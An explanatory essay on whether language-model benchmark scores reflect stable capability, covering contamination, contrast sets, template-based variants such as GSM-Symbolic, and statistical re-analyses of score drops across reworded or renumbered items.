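# Does success on a benchmark show a stable capability across close variants of the same task?

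## What does a benchmark score say about a model, and why test close variants?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do, and a model's score is the share of items it gets right. The models discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that continue a given text piece by piece, after being trained on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology executives now report their company's score on it to shareholders, according to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

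People read a score on those 14,042 questions as evidence that the model can do a kind of task and would do about as well on questions it hasn't been asked. That inference can be wrong, because a model may answer an item correctly and then get it wrong after someone changes a name, a number or the order of the sentences. Researchers therefore test models on close variants, which are changed versions of an item that someone judges to be the same task or nearly the same. A model's stability is the degree to which its results stay the same across repeated runs and close variants.

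### From a score to a capability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. We can observe only the task and the metric. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a capability is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

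Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, treat a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour under stated conditions. They argue that a benchmark score mixes this pattern with the choice of items, the wording of the prompt (the text the model receives), the procedure that extracts an answer from the model's output, and the marking rule. In one of their experiments, further training cut a model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH by nearly half. The model had often given the right answer but kept writing, because a fault in the training had removed the signal that teaches it where to stop. After they restored the signal, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, above its level before the further training.

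The step from score to capability has several parts, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out one at a time. The narrowest is statistical. Let c(x) be 1 if the model answers item x correctly and 0 if it does not. On a benchmark with n items,

score = [c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)] / n.

The researcher wants to know the expected value of c(X), where X is a fresh item from the same source. The score is a sound estimate of that value if the model is independent of the test items, the items are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. The broader conclusion that the model would do equally well on other benchmarks of the same kind also requires evidence that its results are similar across them. Concluding that it can do arithmetic word problems in general further requires an argument that the benchmark captures what matters in that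 task.

This reasoning treats the items as interchangeable. If the names and numbers in a problem are chosen at random, replacing them with others chosen the same way should not change the expected score. But this holds only for the average. A model could score 80% by always solving four out of five types of problem, or by solving problems of every type 80% of the time.

Few benchmarks strictly meet the sampling condition. Bean and colleagues found that only about 17% of benchmarks included any items chosen at random. As an example of the harm, they note that problems in a no-calculator exam use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

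### One problem and three variants

The table below shows an invented school problem and three variants of it. The last two columns give the answers of two imaginary models that cannot do the task. One has stored 15 as the answer to the story about Mia's jam. The other multiplies the first two numbers in the problem and subtracts the third.

| Version | Text | Right answer | Stored answer | Shortcut |
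|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original item | Mia packs 4 boxes with 6 jars of jam each. She sells 9 jars. How many jars does she have left? | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| New numbers | Mia packs 7 boxes with 8 jars of jam each. She sells 19 jars. How many jars does she have left? | 37 | 15 | 37 |
| New wording | Mia sold 9 of her jars of jam. Before that she had packed them all into 4 boxes, 6 jars to a box. How many are left? | 15 | 15 | 30 |
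| Changed condition | Mia packs 4 boxes with 6 jars of jam each. She sells all but 9 jars. How many jars does she have left? | 9 | 15 | 15 |

A perturbation is a change that turns an item into a variant. New numbers and new wording are surface changes because the solution method, multiplying and then subtracting, stays the same. Using the words "all but" is a method-changing edit because the problem then needs no calculation. Both imaginary models get full marks on the original. New numbers, the kind of change used in the benchmark GSM-Symbolic, reveal that one model stored the answer but not that the other uses a shortcut, while new wording does the reverse.

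A wrong answer to a variant also needs interpretation, because the change may have made the problem harder. Seven times eight is a little harder than four times six, and a hurried reader might miss "all but". Few people would call the problem the same task if it had 4,387 boxes of 692 jars, but how much change makes it a different task is a matter of judgement.

### Chance, contamination and narrow triggers

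Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving the original jam problem and an 80% chance of solving the reworded one. If it tries each once, it will get the original right and the variant wrong 16% of the time, even though the rewording made no difference. Running each version repeatedly helps separate luck from an effect of the wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each version once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat the variation they found across rewordings as an upper bound on what the rewording caused.

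A score's margin of error also depends on the number of test items. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a 95% margin of error of at most one percentage point either way for a test of 10,000 items. For 100 items and a score of 80%, the margin is about eight points. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

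Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. It means the model is no longer independent of the test. It can happen without bad faith, because developers collect training text from the same internet where popular benchmarks are published. Bean and colleagues think it has probably raised scores on GSM8K, because models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish training on the test data from training on the test task, which uses knowledge of the tasks in an evaluation. They do not regard training on the test task as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models, because some have had more of it than others.

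A narrow trigger is a feature of an item's exact form that a model relies on to succeed, even though the task doesn't depend on it. In the jam problem, the order of the numbers is a narrow trigger for the model with the shortcut. That model could have the shortcut without ever having seen the item, so searching its training data for copies might not reveal the problem. Running the item again wouldn't reveal it either, because the trigger is there every time. New items may also contain the trigger if the same people write them in the same way. Exposing a narrow trigger requires changing the feature while keeping the task the same.

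### A horse, a word-counter and contrast sets

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission of 13 people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions in which people questioned the horse, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also needed a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst concluded that the horse stopped tapping in response to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face.

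Language datasets turned out to contain similar cues. In natural language inference, a model classifies a hypothesis as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given a premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. The question makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier labelled 67% of the test items in the SNLI dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On the MultiNLI dataset, it reached about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

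The clues came from the habits of the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses. They often contradicted a premise with a negation such as "nobody". They wrote true statements by replacing "dog" with "animal" or a beach with "outdoors", much as the example in their instructions did. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. They split the SNLI test items by whether the simple classifier had solved them. The best full model they tested scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the items the classifier had solved, and 72.7% on the others. Even 72.7% is more than double the rate of blind guessing, so the model had learned something beyond the artifacts, though less than its overall score suggested.

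More test items from the same workers would have contained the same artifacts. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by editing existing test items by hand, in small ways that usually changed the right answer. An item's edited versions form its contrast set. In a collection of film reviews, for instance, changing a few words turned "it all fails miserably" into praise. Across ten datasets, strong models of the time scored between 5 and 26 points lower on the contrast sets than on the original items.

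In NLVR2, one of the ten, the model has to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. It scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, and it got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets. Each original had about two edited versions, so the model would have got roughly 27% of the sets entirely right if success on one version had been independent of success on the others. The actual rate was only slightly higher, so a right answer to the original was weak evidence that the model would also get the edited versions right.

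To check whether the edited items were harder than the originals, team members who had not written them tried them on four of the datasets. On three, they scored at most 3 points lower than on the originals. On the fourth, the reading-comprehension set Quoref, they scored 6.8 points lower and the model scored 15.1 lower, so extra difficulty may explain part of the model's drop there. Gardner and colleagues also accept that nobody can write every close variant of an item, so a contrast set, like any test of this kind, can reveal a failure but cannot confirm a capability.

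### How good a model is, and which model is better

Recht and colleagues replaced every test image in ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model must sort photographs into 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade. The team collected 10,000 new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old images went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential model from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%.

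The order of the models hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, and because 1.11 is greater than 1, better models tended to lose slightly less. If progress had come from years of tuning to the old images, the later models should have lost more. So Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) supports Recht and colleagues' view that the new images were harder, and leaves less of the accuracy drop unexplained. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, the share of people who accept an image's label, which they estimated from about ten people per image. Chance errors in those estimates biased the match. The new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many unclear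 pictures, so a high estimate for a new image was more often due to luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each, keeping those that land heads every time, and mistaking them for two-headed coins. After they measured the images again with 40 people each and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the average drop of 11.7 remained unexplained.

So most of the fall reflected harder images, not a weakness that the old test had hidden. Absolute scores are still hard to interpret, because they depend heavily on how the test images are chosen. Recht and colleagues selected images from their pool in three different ways, all with correct labels, and the choice of method alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

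People use benchmark scores to judge how good a model is and which of two models is better. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that ImageNet supports rankings of models much better than it supports claims about how good each one is, because models that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on other image collections, but their scores changed a great deal.

With language models, even the ranking is less reliable. Outsiders do not know what text each developer used for training, and a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that rankings disagreed strongly, even between benchmarks for similar tasks. The rankings agreed once every model had received the same task-specific training before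 the test. Romanou and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions altered in ways that kept the right answers the same, such as typing errors and paraphrases. Average performance fell by as much as 21%, and a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

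## How are variants built, and how is stability measured?

If rewording a question changes its meaning, or changing a number leaves it without a sensible answer, a model's failure on that variant is not evidence of instability. Researchers build variants by having a language model reword items, filling in templates, adding irrelevant information, having experts edit items, and writing new items to match the old ones. Each method tends to produce different kinds of flawed variants.

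### Rewording by a language model

The easiest way to build variants is to have a language model rewrite the items. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *PertEval* with multiple-choice questions from four MMLU subjects. Their rewriting model paraphrased each question one sentence at a time, using the earlier sentences as context, to change the wording a lot while changing the content little. They also changed the format by reversing the order of the options, relabelling them from A–D to U–X, putting them before the question, or asking the tested model to judge each option separately instead of choosing one.

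A paraphrase may drop a condition or add a hint. To check for this, Li and colleagues asked volunteers to rate pairs of original and altered questions on whether the information, reasoning and answer had stayed the same, and whether the new text was clear. A score of 5 meant a perfect match and 4 was the borderline. Nearly all scores for history, psychology and medicine were above 4, but those for college mathematics ranged from 3.6 to 3.9.

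Li and colleagues also tested the altered versions on questions that every model in a group had answered correctly, because a strong model should still get these right if the meaning is the same. GPT-4-turbo lost less than one point on average after paraphrasing, but 11.5 points on world history when the options came before the question. They attributed this drop to the model, since moving the options doesn't change the content. The check alone can't show whether a drop comes from a bad variant or from the instability the variant is meant to detect, so someone has to read the question to decide.

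*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) relied more heavily on human checking. GPT-4o made small edits of 17 kinds, from misspellings to changes of dialect, and paid crowdworkers checked most kinds in two stages. Workers first judged whether each edit followed the instructions and left the text coherent. They accepted 93% of the edits into casual style but only 50% of those that swapped a simple word for one with a prefix or suffix. Workers then decided afresh what the right answer was. Adding a negation had changed it for 53% of sentences from film reviews and 41% of dialogues, so keeping the original answers would have mislabelled about half of the negated versions.

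Testing a model on its own edits may also inflate its score. When asked to pick out the names of people, places and organisations, GPT-4o, unlike the other models, often did better on the sentences it had edited than on the originals. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that this happened because GPT-4o had left the names unchanged, so they stood out from the rewritten text.

### Templates and distractors

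A template is an item with variables in place of its names and numbers. The jam problem becomes "[name] packs [a] boxes with [b] jars each and sells [c] jars", where c is at most a times b. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 templates from GSM8K problems and generated 50 problems from each. They kept the numbers close to the original range to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. They used software to confirm that the original values met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. They then read ten generated problems per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

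Templates need careful checking because a mistake in one recurs in every problem generated from it. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, describes a stricter procedure for its 150 templates. Software checked the arithmetic and format at 500 random settings per template, and three language models looked for faults. Human experts then reviewed the templates, with four deliberately faulty ones mixed in for each branch of engineering to test whether the reviewers were careful. Every expert rejected all four. The experts also solved one problem from each template before seeing its answer. Of the 504 results that could be compared, 459 agreed with the template's answer to within 1%.

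Distractors are additions meant not to affect the answer. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, put a randomly chosen passage before or after the text in a reading-comprehension test. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead added clauses that look relevant to a problem but aren't needed to solve it. Such a clause is a more demanding test, but it may turn out to be relevant. If we add "two of the jars have cracked lids" to the jam problem, a careful reader may wonder whether Mia threw those two away.

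### Expert edits and newly written items

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 PhD students to edit 279 hard competition problems. The students wrote two versions of each problem, one that the original method still solved and one that it did not. They changed as little text as possible, but both versions had to have a new answer so that a model could not score by repeating a memorized one. A second student checked every answer. The team also re-examined each problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key, although this would miss any mistake they shared.

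The main risk of such edits is making the problem harder. When Huang and colleagues searched by meaning for the problem closest to an edited one, the original almost always came up first. But the students often blocked the original method by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. A model may fail such a problem simply because it is harder, even though its text is close to the original.

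Another approach is to write new items in the style of the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed, which cut the collection from 2,108 problems to 1,419. After a quality audit, the team dropped more problems so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K.

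A new set of problems may be harder or easier than the old one, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

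Matching is hard even with a direct measure of difficulty, as the new ImageNet test showed. Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model of a set of images matched on ratings from n people each. In this model, a share n/(n + k) of the set has the intended range of clarity, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. This k is larger when the images in the pool are more alike in clarity. If k is 4, as in their illustration, 29% of the set resembles the unfiltered pool with ten raters per image, and 9% with forty.

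New items also do not form families, because no problem in GSM1k is a variant of a particular problem in GSM8K. They cover a wider range of problems than templates, which Zhang and colleagues point out can produce only a tiny part of the possible problems. But researchers can use them only to compare average scores, not to identify which items a model solves in one version and fails in another.

### Average drop and spread

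The simplest measure of stability is the average drop, which is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the variants. In PertEval, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's accuracy dropped 22.1 points, from 81.3% on the original questions to 59.2% when they applied all their changes at once.

Some researchers express the drop as a percentage of the original score, which is a problem when scores can also rise. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a loss of 87.5%. The reverse change is a gain of 700%, and the percentage change for a rise from zero is undefined. They recommend Cohen's h, which is the difference between the two scores after each score p is converted to 2 arcsin(√p). Dividing h by π gives a value between −1 and 1, and the two changes in the example become −0.5 and 0.5.

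A small average drop can also hide a good deal of instability on single items, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 2 wrongly answered "yes" when Ackerman and colleagues asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but it answered correctly when they wrote the question in capitals. Across their factual questions, the larger Llama 3 model scored 37% on the originals and 33% on the variants, an average change of −0.04 on their scale. When they ignored the direction of each change, the average was 0.15.

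Spread is the variation in results across variants. It can be measured by the standard deviation or by the gap between the best and worst results. Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged their problems in 50 sets of 100, each with one problem from every template. Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for the model Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone can produce gaps of that size. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving every problem, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The gap would be smaller if the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. A wide range therefore does not by itself show that changing the names and numbers affected the model's performance.

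### Any-correct and all-correct scores

An item family is a set of variants built from one original item. The any-correct score is the share of families in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the all-correct score is the share in which every attempt does. Suppose two models each try every variant once in ten families of four, and each gets 36 of the 40 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
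| Failures | All four variants of one family | One variant in each of four families |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| All-correct score | 90% | 60% |
| Any-correct score | 90% | 100% |

Model A fails every variant in one family and solves all the others. If that family is the only one about percentages, the model probably cannot do percentages, and more practice on such problems might help. Model B solves at least one variant in every family, so it seems to have all the skills, but it fails some variants in four families. A user would want to know what triggers those failures.

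If four failures fell at random among the 40 variants, all four would land in one family only about once in 9,000 times, so Model A's pattern is very unlikely to be luck. Model B's pattern, with the failures in four different families, would occur 59% of the time. Model B may have trouble with certain wordings or may just make occasional random errors, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two. Model A's pattern could also come from a faulty template, which would make a good model appear to fail a whole family. This is a reason to recheck any family that nearly every model fails.

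Both scores depend on how many variants each family has. A model with an independent 90% chance on each variant would get every variant right in 66% of families of four, but in only 12% of families of twenty. Guessing raises the any-correct score, because a model choosing at random among four options would get at least one of four variants right 68% of the time.

Li and colleagues use an all-correct score, which counts a question only if the model correctly answers both the original and the version with all the changes. GPT-4-turbo got both right for 55.5% of questions, so it kept roughly two-thirds of its original successes. They calculate that random guessing would get both right about 6% of the time. Some of the loss came from the model selecting wrong options alongside the right one, which it did on 12% of the original questions and 21.7% of the altered ones. The altered version required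 the model to judge every option, and it's debatable whether that is the same task as picking the best of four.

### Two kinds of reliability

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has standard names for the two comparisons needed in Model B's case. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated administrations of the same test. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between different versions meant to measure the same thing. For established tests of people, values between 0.70 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 are common, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). Low reliability also limits a test's usefulness, because random error weakens its correlation with everything, including the ability it is meant to measure.

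For a language model, a retest means running the same prompt again with the same settings. Researchers often set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that retesting is still necessary at this setting. Tiny rounding differences in the computation or an unannounced model update can still change an answer.

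Measured stability can also depend on how the model is accessed. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares programming interfaces, which researchers normally use for benchmarks, with the chat pages that the public uses. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking had a test-retest reliability of 95.9% through the programming interface and 77.5% through the chat page. Claude Haiku showed almost no difference, at 92.5% and 91.3% respectively.

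Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured stability both across repeated runs and across variants of a prompt. They offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and estimated the sure payment at which a model was indifferent. They put each choice to the models 50 times, then repeated the exercise with 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 versions that added an irrelevant sentence. For Claude Opus 5, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repeated runs and varied by about 0.9 tokens across the rewrites, even after they set aside the most variable fifth. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 hardly varied in either test. The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the more stable model, but a larger spread means less stability, so these figures show the opposite. No choice in this test was right or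 wrong, but on a benchmark a model could be perfectly stable while giving the same wrong answer every time.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) gives an idea of how many versions of a question are needed to measure reliably how hard it is for a given model. It tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples in the prompt. Difficulty estimates from a single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65. Averaging all 32 raised this to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

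### Ability, phrasing and noise

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can interpret a benchmark score without a theory of what capability is. Most evaluations, they say, tacitly use classical test theory, which was developed for people and treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. That may be reasonable for human slips. But a change of wording can push a language model's results up or down systematically, so they add a term for it:

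result on item i = ability on item i + shift due to phrasing + noise,

or φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the phrasing. They assume that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways to phrase the question. This assumption is what gives "ability" a definite value. Without it, we could add five points to the ability and take five off every shift, and the equation would fit the results equally well.

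Suppose a model solves the published wording of a question in 70% of a very large number of runs. That many runs average out the noise, but the 70% is still the sum of the model's ability and the shift caused by the wording. The ability could be 70% with no shift, 60% with a wording that happens to suit the model, or 85% with one that does not. More runs of the same wording will give 70% again. Adding more questions with one wording each may not help either, because the shifts may all be in the same direction if the same people wrote the questions.

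With several wordings per question, the shifts can begin to average out, but they do so fully only if the wordings are a fair sample of how people would naturally ask the question. Nobody has a list of those wordings to sample from. A rewriting model that turns everything into tidy formal prose, for example, would add its own shift. Jo and Wilson show that in that case the average converges to the ability plus the rewriting method's bias, which is an improvement if the new wordings are closer to natural usage than the old ones were.

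Jo and Wilson estimate the margin of error with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole item families at random and recalculates the score. Twenty versions of one question therefore count as one family rather than twenty independent results. Mixed-effects models serve a similar purpose by separately estimating the variation between items and the variation within them.

Researchers tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme or spotting sarcasm, with 20 phrasings per question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the phrasings by up to 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than its average over the phrasings, while two others scored higher. Some rankings also changed; on questions about causation, a Qwen model with 3 billion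 parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) beat one with 7 billion on the original wording but lost to it over the 20 phrasings.

Jo and Wilson also report that results on a single question typically differed from that question's average by 10 to 50 points, depending on the model and task. This is weaker evidence than the differences in average accuracy, because their description suggests that they ran each phrasing only once. Each result would then be either 0 or 100%, and a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would show a spread of 50 points even if phrasing had no effect. Those differences in average accuracy are based on thousands of answers per task, so chance cannot easily explain a gap of 15 points. In a smaller trial of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings per question, the gaps were between 0 and 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat larger on graduate-level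 science questions.

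## Do scores fall when only the names and numbers change?

Changing the names and numbers in a school problem doesn't change the method for solving it, so a model that knows the method should do about as well on the new version. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tested this on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by turning problems into functions that generate new versions. Later that year, Mirzadeh and colleagues did something similar with the easier problems of GSM8K. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, became the best-known test of this kind, and they took its results as evidence that language models do not reason. Two other teams have since re-analysed those results and found that scores did fall for some models, but that chance and larger numbers in the new problems explain much of the apparent failure of reasoning.

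### What GSM-Symbolic found

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 50 variants each. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on it, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt began with eight worked examples. They ran all but the two o1 models with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

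Of the 25 models, 22 had a lower average score on the variants than on the 100 original problems. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%. The strongest models changed less. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 94.9% and o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%, while o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops.

The study also changed the names and the numbers separately. Changing only the names left the average scores close to the original ones. Changing only the numbers lowered the averages and made the scores vary more between sets of problems. Changing both had a larger effect.

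Another experiment made the problems longer by adding clauses. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A longer version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% on the standard variants to 64.8% with one added clause and 44.8% with two. On the same three sets, GPT-4o scored 94.9%, 93.9% and 88.0%, while o1-preview showed no overall decline, with 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%.

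Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the accelerating decline in most models was a sign of pattern-matching. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) re-analysed the results and pointed out that every extra calculation is another chance to make a mistake, so accuracy would fall exponentially even if a model always chose the right steps. That is correct, but it probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The longest phone problem takes about eight calculations, compared with four for the standard one, and Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82% to 45%. If its error rate per calculation had stayed constant, its score would have fallen only to about 67%. The model seems to have made more mistakes in the steps themselves or in working out which ones to take. In any case, a phone bill with three rates and a discount is a harder problem than the original, so a lower score on it is weak evidence of instability.

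Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these results, and from a test with irrelevant information discussed below, that models probably do not reason logically, which they define as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They proposed that models instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

### The spread that chance would produce

Part of the case for this conclusion was that scores differed between the 50 sets of 100 problems, although every set came from the same templates. Ivanova and colleagues asked how much difference we should expect from a model with a steady rate of mistakes. If a model has an independent chance p of solving each of n problems, the standard deviation of its score is

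SD = √[p(1 − p)/n].

For p = 0.88 and n = 100, the expected standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points. About two-thirds of the sets would then give scores between 85% and 91%, and an occasional set would give a score below 82% or above 94%. The table compares the expected and actual standard deviations for five of the models.

| Model | Average score on the variants | Expected SD (points) | Actual SD (points) |
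|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemma2-9b | 79.1% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6% | 4.4 | 2.9 |

The scores varied less than the formula predicts. Ivanova and colleagues think this is because some templates are easier than others.

The same formula explains why scores varied more on the longer problems. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a model whose average falls from 90% towards 50% will show a wider spread whatever the cause of its mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the wider spread meant pattern-matching was becoming harder.

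### Did the averages really fall?

A model's scores can have an ordinary spread and still be lower on average on the variants. But the original score it is compared with comes from only 100 problems, each of which the model tried once. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error on the original score alone is about six points either way, roughly the size of many of the reported falls.

Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found a statistically significant difference for only four. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better. When they tested the largest model from each of seven families as a group, they found some evidence of a general decline, significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The evidence was weaker when they used the smallest model from each family instead.

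Two of the four individual results may come from errors in the published table, which lists identical variant scores for different models. Separate runs are unlikely to match exactly. Mirzadeh and colleagues list Gemma-7b at 50% on the originals and its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, at 33%, but both at 25.6% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.25. The two versions of Llama3-8b are listed at 61% and 74% on the originals, but both at 74.6% on the variants.

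The second re-analysis supports this suspicion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, so its apparent 24-point fall disappeared. Llama3-8b, which had seemed to improve by 14 points, fell from 55.0% on the originals to 47.4% on the variants. Some other scores differed considerably from the published ones, and Długosz and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the model files had changed since 2024.

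They also used a more suitable statistical method. Ivanova and colleagues had only each model's total scores, so they could not take account of which variants belonged to which original. Długosz and colleagues had the answer to every problem and fitted a mixed-effects model, which compares each original with its own variants:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + uₜ.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ accounts for template t being easier or harder than average. We want to estimate b, the effect of being a variant after adjusting for the template's difficulty. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. If the ratio is 0.5 and a model has an 80% chance of solving an original (odds of four to one), it has about a 67% chance of solving a variant (odds of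 two to one).

Długosz and colleagues measured the uncertainty in b with a clustered bootstrap, as Jo and Wilson did, and refitted the equation 2,000 times for each model. Scores fell by a statistically significant amount for eight of the 20 models and rose significantly for none. Phi-2's score fell by 20 points, from 60.0% to 39.7%, and the other seven fell by 7 to 9 points. An earlier version of the analysis, which fitted the equation once for each model, also found significant changes for two other models.

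After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's result remained significant. This doesn't show that the other models were stable, because a test with 100 originals can miss a real fall. 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. Eight results were significant before the correction, when we would expect about one in 20 tests if there were no real effect. However, the results are not independent, because several models are versions of one another and all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those originals were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants, even if none had memorised anything.

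### Larger numbers and arithmetic slips

The originals were probably easier. Ivanova and colleagues looked at the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues used as an illustration. In the original problem, Sophie buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings her nephew's collection to 62 toys, and the tube holds 14 balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem. The software check on the templates would not have caught this, because the original numbers meet the template's one condition, that the toys add up to the total.

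To estimate the effect of larger numbers on accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues gave two of the models plain additions of different lengths and used the results to calculate each model's chance of getting all three calculations right in the bouncy-ball problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers in a range that included the original ones and 82.1% with the template's larger numbers. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. This estimate came from a single template, so it could not show how common the problem was.

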